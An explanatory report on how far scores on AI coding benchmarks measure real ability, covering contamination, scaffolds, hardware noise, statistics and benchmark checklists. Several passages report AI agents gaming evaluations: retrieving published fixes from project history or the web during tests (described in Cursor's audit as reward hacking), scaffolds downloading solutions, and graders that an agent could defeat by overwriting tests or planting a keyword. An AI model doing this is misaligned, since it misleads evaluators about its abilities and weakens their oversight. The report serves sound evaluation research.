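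Gorinova and colleagues want graders to check properties that any good solution should have, such as reusing existing code instead of duplicating it. They think the central unsolved problem is stating what a system should achieve without prescribing how. The `LOG_WARNING()` criterion shows the difficulty, since it comes close to requiring one particular way of writing the code.

METR's method could test the rubrics directly. Maintainers who had not written a rubric would review high-scoring and low-scoring solutions, mixed with human-written changes, without knowing the scores or who wrote the code. If they accepted far more of the high-scoring solutions than the low-scoring ones, the rubric would have predictive validity. Cognition is best placed to run this test because it has the private tasks and the maintainers.

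### Work that is hard to score

Rubrics work best when an expert can say in advance what a good answer would contain. That is hard to do for research, where much of the skill is in choosing a useful problem. METR included some tasks of this kind in its November 2026 evaluation of skills relevant to AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these skills are improving fast and that the progress is getting harder to measure.

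Models did worse on tasks that required judgment than on coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's employees considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first task is much closer to a software researcher's job. The second does not involve code, but it suggests that a model can be excellent at work that tests can check and still be a mediocre judge of quality.

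Part of the explanation may be how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Developers can use tests to reward code automatically, but it is much harder to automate a reward for choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. If so, models will tend to improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to turn into benchmarks.

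*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar shortfall at Epoch AI. Hong tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on real tasks from the organisation's work. None met the standard it expects of employees. This is one employer's standard, and its work is not mainly software development, but the result shows that leading the benchmarks still does not guarantee acceptable work.

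These results don't establish a fixed limit. A verdict of "not useful" can hide progress, because a proposal that needs one correction and a worthless proposal both count as failures.

It is harder to tell whether the gap between passing tests and gaining acceptance is closing, because both rates could be rising at the same speed. METR's trend was too uncertain to show whether the gap was closing even for the older models, and Cognition has changed FrontierCode's tasks and criteria, so its June and October scores don't form a trend. The best evidence would come from repeating METR's review with current models. Their scores on SWE-bench Verified are so high that they can hardly rise further, so any large increase in acceptance would narrow the gap.

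## Can a high score come from something other than coding ability?

A system can pass the tests and satisfy a maintainer by copying the project's published fix. A score earned this way is weak evidence of how the system would handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet. When the coding-tool company Cursor blocked access to published fixes, Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The scaffold, the hardware and chance also affect scores.

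### Solutions remembered from training

OpenAI looked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 had the description, the gold patch and the tests. It had 15 turns to elicit task details that the other model had not been given, and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much new information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions.

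All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only the ID of a Django task, Gemini described the bug (usernames could end in a line break) and wrote out the exact fix, which nobody could work out from an ID. The other published examples are less conclusive. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and its fix also checked for a missing password, as the gold patch does. A careful programmer might have added that check without seeing the patch. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment that the fix had deleted, but the comment was in the project's public code before the fix.

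The probe shows that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks were affected. A model that reproduces memorized material during 15 turns of questioning may not use it when asked only to fix a bug.

GPT-5.2 used a remembered detail in ordinary work on another Django task. The hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and decided to implement it. It could have learned this without seeing the benchmark, because Django's release notes describe the parameter.

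### Finding the right file without looking

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested for memorization indirectly. They gave ten models a project's name and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

Some issues mention the file, and for others a model can guess it from general knowledge of how Python projects are organised. The researchers therefore compared SWE-bench with newer issues from the same projects and with issues from seven other popular projects, such as NumPy and PyTorch. They also separately scored the issues that contain no file path or import statement. The table gives the averages for the ten models, calculated from the paper's charts.

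| Source of the issues | All issues | Issues without a path or import |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Issues from other popular projects | 50.4% | 37.4% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models remember individual SWE-bench tasks and are biased towards the 12 projects that the tasks come from. The averages fit the first conclusion better than the second. On newer issues, the models did no better in SWE-bench's projects than in the others, so knowing the projects well doesn't seem to have been enough to improve their results.

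Differences between the sets could explain part of the drop. Reviewers removed unclear issues from Verified, which makes its files easier to identify. Projects also move files over time, so a model's knowledge of a project may be out of date for newer issues.

In another test, the models saw only the code just before each change in the gold patch and had to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. Many fixes in Verified are only a line or two long, so some of these matches could be good guesses. Repeating the test on newer issues would have shown how often guessing works, but the researchers didn't do this.

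They did make that comparison when they removed whole functions and asked the models to rewrite them. They measured the share of five-token sequences in each answer that also occurred in the developers' version. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on Verified and 18.2% on the newer issues from the same projects.

### Disguising the repository

Remembering where a bug is doesn't necessarily raise a score, since an agent with access to the repository might have found it anyway. To measure the effect on scores, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the repositories in SWE-bench Verified. They renamed files, classes and functions consistently, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered the code within files, rewrote code near the bug without fixing it, and reworded the issue. Where they changed the code, they ran the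 tests to check that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

Gemini's larger loss may reflect the choice of tasks, because it attempted only the 300 with the strongest signs of contamination. For the other three models, the new names had the largest effect, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points on their own. Rewording the issue lowered scores by at most 2 points.

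The new names may also have made the code harder to understand, even for someone who had never seen Django, because calling a database query a "ledger" is misleading. The researchers checked for this with 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. If it had lost the same proportion as on Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer with the disguise. This suggests that familiarity explains much of the loss on Verified, but a test of one model on 110 tasks can't rule out a smaller effect from confusing names.

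Familiarity also saves a good deal of searching. On one Django task, an agent reached the same fix in both versions but took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one. Familiarity added several points to these four models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, but they kept most of their score without it. None of the four was among the strongest models of the time.

### Why unfair tests make contamination worse

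Memorization helps most on tasks with overly strict tests. A capable model can solve a fair task without having seen the fix, but when the tests require a detail that the description leaves out, it has to recall the fix or guess the detail.

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks are unfair because they depend on an unstated detail. Two equally good programming models solve all the fair tasks, but one has memorized the missing detail for half of the unfair tasks and the other for none, so the first scores 5 points higher. As models improve, they solve nearly all the fair tasks, and the unfair ones account for more of the remaining differences in score.

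GPT-5.2's score on SWE-bench Verified may partly reflect memory rather than coding ability. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. Memory may not explain all 31 successes, but a difference of 6.2 points would be enough to distort a comparison between leading models.

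Contamination can also hide faulty tests. Benchmark makers often look for faults among the tasks that no system solves, so they can miss a faulty task once a single model has passed it from memory.

### Dated, private and newly written tasks

The simplest protection against contamination is to use tasks created after the model was trained. SWE-rebench, which supplied the 110 tasks for the disguise experiment, keeps collecting new issues for this purpose. A task stops offering this protection once a newer model trains on it, so the set has to keep changing, and scores from March and September are then based on different tasks. Even if a model never saw a mined task's fix in training, it may find the fix on the web during the test.

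Private repositories avoid both problems, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, points out that Cursor builds, runs and scores its own benchmark, CursorBench, without disclosing how many tasks it has. Cursor's own model didn't rank first in May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7 led with 64.8% and Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%, but readers still have to trust Cursor's choice of tasks.

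Newly written tasks such as DeepSWE's, which have no earlier fix, can be published for inspection, but their solutions can then become public over time, as with any other published task. Two tasks were removed from version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, because their solutions had become public.

OpenAI recommends private, newly written tasks and asks benchmark makers to publish more carefully. They can password-protect the files or include a marker string that lets model developers filter them out of training data. The marker works only if developers do the filtering, and neither measure removes a project's own code and release notes from the web.

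A benchmark with less contamination can still be invalid in other ways. OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. That was part of the reason OpenAI recommended Pro, but it later judged about 30% of Pro's tasks to be broken. Similar results on older and newer code in RealClassEval also suggest that exposure doesn't always raise scores. The best arrangement is probably a public set that anyone can check and a private set of similar difficulty. If a model did much better on the public set, contamination would be a likely reason.

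### Answers available during the test

Sometimes the issue contains the solution, because the user who reported the bug also proposed a fix. *SWE-Bench+* put the rate of such leaks at 32.67%, according to Gorinova and colleagues. That figure includes solutions in the comments below an issue. SWE-bench doesn't pass those comments on to the system, so the share of usable leaks is probably lower. An assistant should use fixes that real users propose, but success on such a task is weak evidence that it can diagnose a fault.

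Agents can also pass a task by finding an existing solution. In May 2026, Datacurve found that Claude Opus models had recovered solutions to SWE-Bench Pro tasks from the project history stored with the code, as reported in Machine Herald's *DeepSWE Benchmark Puts GPT-5.5 First, Exposes Systematic Grading Errors in SWE-Bench Pro* (2026). The following month, Cursor published a larger audit by Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, which used a model to classify records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 according to whether the agent had worked out the fix or retrieved it. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieved. Most often, the agent had found the merged change or the repaired file on the public web.

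Jain reports no check of these labels against human ones, but a second experiment doesn't depend on the labels. Cursor reran the benchmark without the project history and with internet access limited to installing software packages. Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

These losses are much smaller than they would be if agents could solve none of the tasks whose fixes they had retrieved. Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix for tasks worth about 55 points (63% of 87.1). If the 14 points it lost all came from those tasks, it could still solve about three-quarters of them without looking up the answer. An agent that copies a fix may well be able to write one, though copying doesn't show that it can.

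Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual. The table shows some of the models, each at its highest effort setting except Composer 2.5, for which Jain lists only one.

| Model | Usual access | Restricted access | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
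| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points with the usual access and by 6 with restricted access. The restriction also moved Composer 2.5 from about 3 points ahead of Opus 4.6 to more than 4 behind. Looking up answers therefore exaggerated progress between model generations and changed the ranking.

Cursor has an interest in showing that public benchmarks are unreliable, since it promotes its own, but it also reported a large drop in its own model's score. The size of the drop depends on the setup. Agents looked for published fixes more often when instructed to keep working without stopping, and SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed future commit history from the environments they distribute. Blocking internet access also removes documentation that developers normally consult, which could account for some of the drop.

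Whether looking up a fix counts as cheating depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. A developer who finds an existing fix for a bug should use it. But most bugs in a company's private code have no published fix, so an agent's success at finding published fixes doesn't carry over to those bugs. Evaluators can restrict access to published fixes, or allow it and review how the agent got its answer. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests using AI to read the records of attempts, because there are too many for people to check.

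### One model in many scaffolds

Two companies can report different scores for the same model because they ran it in different scaffolds. Gorinova and colleagues collected the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model completed 58.0% of the tasks in Claude Code, 62.9% in Terminus 2 (a simple scaffold from the benchmark's makers), 75.3% in Capy and 79.8% in ForgeCode.

The Terminal-Bench team found that in several attempts ForgeCode's scaffold had downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the agent's instructions, and changed those scores to zero. ForgeCode (2026) had reported 81.8% in March, so the 79.8% may already include this correction.

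At the other end of the range, faults in the benchmark lowered Claude Code's score. In May 2026, the team repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Some had depended on outside software that had since changed, and others hadn't allowed enough time or memory for a valid approach. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points on the repaired version, the most of any combination shown, which would bring its score to about 70%. Without ForgeCode and Claude Code, scores still ranged from 62.9% to 75.3% across scaffolds.

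A scaffold can lower a score by being slow. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re moved OpenAI models from the company's own Codex scaffold to Terminus 2. Accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points because the models ran out of time, and a larger budget for each task closed the gap.

Limits on turns and spending also affect how fast AI appears to be improving. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro have risen from 23.3%, for example, but GPT-5 got that starting score under tight limits. According to memU, GPT-5 at high effort scored 25.9% with 50 turns and $2 per task, and 41.8% in longer runs. Letting the old model work longer would therefore have produced about 16 points of the apparent progress.

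### Hardware and other running conditions

An agent installs software, runs tests and compiles code throughout its attempt, whereas a HumanEval grader runs each solution once. If the machine briefly runs out of memory, the agent's attempt can fail even though the agent did nothing wrong.

In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allowances of computing resources and found a 6-point gap in scores between the smallest and the largest (p < 0.01). ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) explains that extra resources, up to about three times the specified amount, mainly prevented accidental failures. Beyond that, they let agents solve tasks they couldn't solve before, for example by making it possible to use approaches that need a lot of memory.

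Removing accidental failures makes a score more accurate, but the second effect changes the task. *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability* summarises Anthropic's advice to be sceptical of differences under 3 points unless the testers have published their configuration. Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0 and gave every task eight hours, a limit that the leading models rarely reach.

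### Test the whole system or use a common scaffold?

Gorinova and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat the agent as a whole system because developers don't use a model alone. A model can work well in one scaffold and badly in another, so they consider a leaderboard that credits the model with the whole result misleading. They want every entry to specify the scaffold, environment and dataset version, and to include at least one test that varies something other than the model. Their employer, Tessl, sells tools for coding agents and so benefits if buyers believe that the parts around the model matter, but the measurements from Terminal-Bench support that claim.

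In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs every model in the same scaffold, Terminus 2, so that differences in scaffold can't explain differences in score. This makes sense for tracking models over time, but a common scaffold can still favor some models. Companies may train a model to use particular tools, and that model may do worse in Terminus 2 than in its company's own product.

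Someone choosing an assistant should look at the score of the product they would use, with its own scaffold. Someone studying models needs scores from at least two scaffolds, to see whether the models' ranking stays the same. For safety decisions, the highest score from any legitimate scaffold matters most, since a poor result in one scaffold doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

The choice of agent harness may matter less for newer models. On the repaired Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, while Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. These gaps are far smaller than those for Opus 4.6 but still larger than the gap between the table's top two models.

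### Chance

Even with identical models, scaffolds and machines, a score depends partly on which tasks are in the benchmark. If a system solves a share p of n tasks, and the tasks are an independent random sample of some larger body of work, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.16 / 500), or about 3.5 points either way. On DeepSWE's 113 tasks, the margin is about 7.4 points, so a score of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 87%.

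Benchmark tasks aren't a random sample, and many come from the same project. A system that solves one Django task will probably do better on other Django tasks, so 500 related tasks provide less information than 500 unrelated ones. With m tasks per project and a correlation of r between results in the same project, the margin of error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)r). SWE-bench Verified averages about 42 tasks per project, so even a weak correlation of 0.05 would widen its margin from 3.5 points to about 6. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, notes that standard errors corrected for grouping can be more than three times the usual ones.

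Running the benchmark several times reduces only part of the uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which arises because a model answers differently each time, from data noise, which arises from the choice of tasks. With K runs, the variance of the average score is

(V + W / K) / n

Let q be the system's chance of solving a given task. V is the variance of q across tasks, and W is the average of q(1 − q). Suppose a system always solves 70% of the tasks, never solves 10%, and solves the other 20% half the time. Its average score is 80%, V is 0.11 and W is 0.05. With 500 tasks, the margin of error is 3.5 points for one run and 3.0 for ten. Even with unlimited runs it would be 2.9 points, because the tasks would still be the same 500.

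Repeated runs help more in testing whether one system beats another on those particular tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even when the models were set to always choose the most likely next word, partly because of tiny rounding differences in the computation.

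Small differences early in an attempt can determine whether it succeeds. In two runs on the same Django task, a model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation, detecting a true improvement of 2 points takes about 9 runs of each system, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes about 36. Their models solved between about 15% and 65% of the tasks, so the number of runs needed may differ for current systems. A single run is still not enough to support a claim of a 1- or 2-point gain.

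It also helps to compare results task by task, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Suppose one assistant solves 80% of 500 tasks and another solves 77%. Treating the results as separate samples gives the 3-point difference a margin of error of about 5.1 points. But if only the first assistant solved 35 of the tasks and only the second solved another 20, a task-by-task comparison reduces the margin to about 2.9 points. The difference is then barely significant, because the tasks on which the two agree no longer add noise.

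The margins on a leaderboard may cover only some of this uncertainty. Terminal-Bench lists GPT-5.5's score as 83.4% with a margin of 2.2 points, but the formula gives about 7.7 points for one run on 89 tasks. With five runs per task, the margin would still be about 3.5 points if every task were equally difficult, and wider if difficulty varied. The published margin therefore probably leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

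Repeated runs also measure consistency, which an average doesn't show. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, whereas pass@k requires only one success. Devstral-2, an open model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt, 76.2% at least once in five attempts, and only 49.1% all five times. The last figure matters more to a developer who can't easily check the result.

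## How do benchmark authors define, check and report these threats?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Authors mention other threats to validity more often, usually in a short section near the end of the paper, but seldom measure how much those threats change the scores.

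### Do authors say what they are measuring?

Readers can't judge whether a set of tasks covers a construct that the authors haven't named. Berndt and colleagues looked for the construct in the publications that introduced the nine benchmarks in recent model reports. They left out FrontierSWE because its introductory blog post had too little information. Of the other eight publications, only those for DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual state a construct explicitly. The researchers inferred the rest from how each publication describes its tasks. For example, the SWE-Bench Pro publication says the benchmark captures the complexity and diversity of real software development, so they labelled its construct "software development capability". Its tasks cover only the part of that capability that involves changing a repository to meet a written description.

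Berndt and colleagues also checked what seven of the benchmarks record about each task. Six name the repository, four give the programming language and only two give any measure of difficulty. Without such a measure, nobody can correct for task difficulty, a correction that cut the 30-point gap between Python and Java in *Multi-SWE-bench* by 9 points.

The study is preliminary. One researcher assigned the labels with help from a language model, and the team did not examine how the benchmark makers had validated their tasks. The study shows what the publications omit, but these omissions don't make any of the benchmarks invalid.

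Bean and colleagues cover far more benchmarks, but few of them are about code. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024 by keyword, then used GPT-4o mini to narrow the 2,189 matches to 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and answered set questions about the 445 that qualified. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, although nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. More than a quarter used only constructed tasks, and fewer than a tenth used complete real-world ones.

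Only about 25 of these benchmarks (5.7%) concerned code generation. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, such as FrontierCode. Its percentages are approximate because most papers had a single reviewer, and on the 46 papers that two people reviewed, chance-corrected agreement was 0.524, where 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means the two reviewers would give the same answer about 76% of the time.

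Vague constructs encourage readers to generalise too far. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, a 2026 position paper, criticises researchers and companies for treating scores on a few benchmarks as evidence of broad coding ability. It presents its own set of tasks built around Django and reports that rankings from one benchmark often failed to hold on another.

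### Do authors check their tasks and tests?

*Position: Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest review of code benchmarks, covering 672 from 2014 to 2025. Two people read each paper and recorded whether it mentioned particular precautions, and two more helped settle disagreements. According to their counts, 46% of the benchmarks had no quality check and 79.8% did nothing about contamination. When building their tests, 82.5% ignored code coverage (how much of a program the tests run). Only a third repeated their evaluations to allow for chance.

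These figures describe what authors wrote, which may differ from what they did. They miss a team that checked every task without mentioning it, and they count a quick spot check if the paper mentions one. The figures also don't show whether the checks worked. SWE-bench Verified would count as checked because developers had reviewed its tasks, yet OpenAI later found serious faults in many of them.

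Cao and colleagues warn that the number of flawed benchmarks keeps growing. They also report that the proportion of benchmarks whose makers attend to data quality has increased, so much of that growth comes from the rising number of benchmarks. Of the benchmarks published in 2024, 84 had manual checks, compared with 193 of those published in 2025.

Python appears in 409 of the benchmarks in the review, compared with 229 for Java and 160 for C++. Cao and colleagues give Python's share as 71.5%, but that is 409 out of 572, a smaller total that also appears in the paper. Out of the larger total of 672, it would be 61%. Other languages are becoming more common, with 29 new benchmarks for Rust in 2025 alone.

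The team surveyed 49 researchers, about half of whom had built a code benchmark, to find out why authors skip precautions. Some knew what they should do but lacked the time, and others did not see the need. More than 15% were unaware that tasks should represent the scope a benchmark claims to cover. Over 40% thought it unimportant to publish details of the hardware and software used, though hardware settings alone changed scores on Terminal-Bench by 6 points.

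### What the checklists ask for

Cao and colleagues turned their findings into How2Bench, a list of 55 criteria ranked by importance, and Bean and colleagues published a shorter list with eight headings. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a third, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, for tests in which a system acts over many steps.

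Zhu and colleagues start from two conditions, task validity and outcome validity. Task validity requires that a system can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being measured. Outcome validity requires that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the system completed the task, so false acceptances and false rejections both violate it.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, did not fully protect its tests from the agent. It kept them in a password-protected archive on the same machine, but an agent could list and overwrite the archive's files without the password. The agent could therefore replace every test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work.

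The table shows items from the three checklists that bear on the choice of tasks, the range of languages and the scoring.

| Concern | What benchmark makers should do | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Define the range of possible tasks and sample from it, rather than taking whatever is at hand | Bean and colleagues |
| Choice of tasks | Check that every task falls within the stated scope and that together they cover it | Cao and colleagues |
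| Languages | State what the benchmark covers and which parts of the construct it leaves out | Bean and colleagues |
| Scoring | Have people verify the tests, and measure the tests' quality, for example by coverage | Zhu and colleagues |
| Scoring | Write a program that solves each task automatically, to prove that it can be solved | Zhu and colleagues |
| Scoring | Investigate odd results, such as agents failing easy tasks but passing hard ones | Zhu and colleagues |
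| Scoring | Measure how accurate and consistent an AI judge is and how often it agrees with people | Zhu and colleagues |
| Reporting | Estimate how much any remaining flaw changes the scores | Zhu and colleagues |

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and found that seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity. None met every reporting criterion, and eight lacked any acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

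The best evidence that such a checklist helps comes from CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent tells a database to pause and infers hidden data from how long the reply takes. The grader only looked for the word `SLEEP` in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query, even if the command never ran. Applying the checklist exposed this fault, which had inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

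The total score on the checklist is less informative, because Zhu and colleagues give one point for each item. A benchmark could satisfy nearly all of them and still have a fault as damaging as SWE-Lancer's. *BetterBench* (2024), an earlier checklist for AI benchmarks in general, asks developers to acknowledge that it sets only a minimum standard. It also asks them not to game the assessment, for instance by updating the date of their last code check without checking the code.

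### "Our tasks are in Python"

Software engineering papers usually have a section called "Threats to Validity". Sjøberg and Bergersen found that much of what authors write there about construct validity concerns something else. When authors did describe a real threat to construct validity, they most often discussed having too few indicators of a concept and seldom asked whether they had defined the concept well.

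Some benchmark papers discuss construct validity without showing that they measure what they intend to. In *DePro* (2026), a study of how language models debug contest programs, the paragraph on construct validity says only that the authors documented their procedures and published their prompts. That helps others repeat the study but doesn't show that it measures debugging skill. *LLVM-Bench* (2026), a set of 423 compiler repairs, asks whether its metrics capture success at fixing issues, but answers only by listing them: whether a patch can be applied, whether the result compiles and whether it resolves the issue. The list doesn't show how often the tests accept a wrong repair.

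Benchmark papers tend to acknowledge that covering a single language limits their results, then defend the choice with reasons that don't address the limit. *COFFE* (2025), a benchmark of how efficiently generated code runs, acknowledges that results in C++ and Java may differ from its results in Python, then notes that Python is one of the two most popular languages on GitHub and that most code benchmarks use it. Python's popularity affects how many developers the results matter to, but it isn't evidence of how a model's C++ would perform.

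Another common reply is that the method would work in any language. *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that rewrites 714 Python programs to make them more complex, and calls support for other languages mainly an engineering effort. That may be true of the tool, but models could perform much better or worse on complex Java than on complex Python. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026), which tests only Java, says that its scores may not transfer to other languages but that its conclusions about the method should hold in all of them. It proposes further experiments to confirm this but does not estimate how much the scores might change.

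In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) distinguish more clearly between claims that hold in any language and claims tested only on Python. They detect errors by having a model write several programs for the same task and comparing the outputs. If two programs disagree on an input, at least one must be wrong, so the probability of disagreement can be at most twice the probability of error. This bound is a mathematical result, so it holds in any language. Their finding that disagreement reveals about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model makes errors comes from HumanEval and another set of short Python problems. They warn that this finding may not hold elsewhere and ask others to repeat the experiment.

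*CangjieBench* (2026), which covers the new language Cangjie, goes further by predicting where its findings will hold. Models often failed there because their code broke the language's grammar, and a short grammar reference closed most of the gap. The authors attribute this pattern to static typing (types are fixed before the program runs) and a shortage of public code. They expect the same pattern in other new general-purpose languages but not in dynamically typed ones. Other researchers can test this prediction, unlike a general caveat that "results may not generalise".

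Measuring a threat is better still. Siddeeq and colleagues found that a limit on output length had cut off some models' answers and left 36 programs unreadable. They raised the limit, regenerated the answers and reported that one result changed. They also name two tasks whose tests can't detect whether a program handles simultaneous operations safely, so readers can exclude them.

### A weak statement and a strong one

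Suppose a team invents 200 short Python functions, writes tests for them and finds that the best model passes 172, or 86%. A typical statement of threats might read:

> Our tasks are in Python and we wrote them ourselves, so the results may not generalise to other languages or to industrial code. But Python is widely used, and we plan to add more languages. We use pass@1, a standard metric, to ensure construct validity.

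The team could have written this before collecting any data, and it would fit almost any Python benchmark. A stronger version would say what the score means, how wrong it might be and what result would count against it:

> The score estimates how often a model writes a correct, self-contained Python function from a complete description in one attempt. We make no claim about other languages, changes to existing code or unclear requests. Two programmers who had not written the tasks checked 100 of the best model's 172 passing solutions, chosen at random, and all 28 failing ones. Six of the passing solutions were wrong, and two of the failing ones were right, so we estimate that the model solved about 164 of the 200 tasks (82%). On translated contest problems, some models do as well in Rust as in Python and others do far worse, so we can't predict performance in Rust from our scores. To measure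 it, we would translate every task, confirm that a reference solution passes each set of tests, and compare the results task by task. If a model lost more than 10 points, we would advise Rust developers to ignore its Python score. We also don't know whether our ranking of models holds for real code. To find out, we would run at least 12 models of widely different ability on functions from private projects, with access to the surrounding code. If the two rankings had a correlation below 0.7, we would advise against using our benchmark to choose a model for such work.

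If 94% of the 172 passing solutions are right, that makes about 162, and adding the two wrongly failed solutions gives a corrected total of about 164. Six errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true error rate of about 3% to 12%, so the corrected score could be from about 76% to 85%. The correction applies only to this model, because the tests might catch another model's mistakes more or less often.

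The proposed Rust test is also large enough to be useful. If a model's results differed between the two languages on 30 of the 200 tasks, the margin of error on the change in its score would be about 5 points. A 10-point loss would then be hard to attribute to chance. The thresholds of 10 points and 0.7 are judgments, but stating them in advance prevents the team from explaining away a bad result.

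Checking 128 solutions at 15 minutes each would take 32 hours, or 64 if both programmers checked every one. Translating the tasks would take longer. A small team may not have time for the Rust experiment, but it can still narrow its claim to Python, which takes no extra experiments. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) restricts its empirical claims to Python, even though its authors think their method would work in other languages. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) similarly narrows its construct from "performance" in general to the running time of single Python functions.

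### Should every leaderboard have an audit trail?

A good statement of these threats in the original paper doesn't help someone who sees only a percentage in a sales presentation. Ganhotra therefore proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany the score and cover how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's makers did about leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also show a score for that part alone.

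He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported that the model scored 73.1% on one of these, Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and did not say what the tasks were or how anyone had checked them.

The main objection is cost. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers examined each of 286 suspicious tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. If each took half an hour, the reviews would take about 715 hours. Reviewing all 731 public tasks the same way would take more than 1,800 hours. Many university groups can't afford this, though a large AI company easily can.

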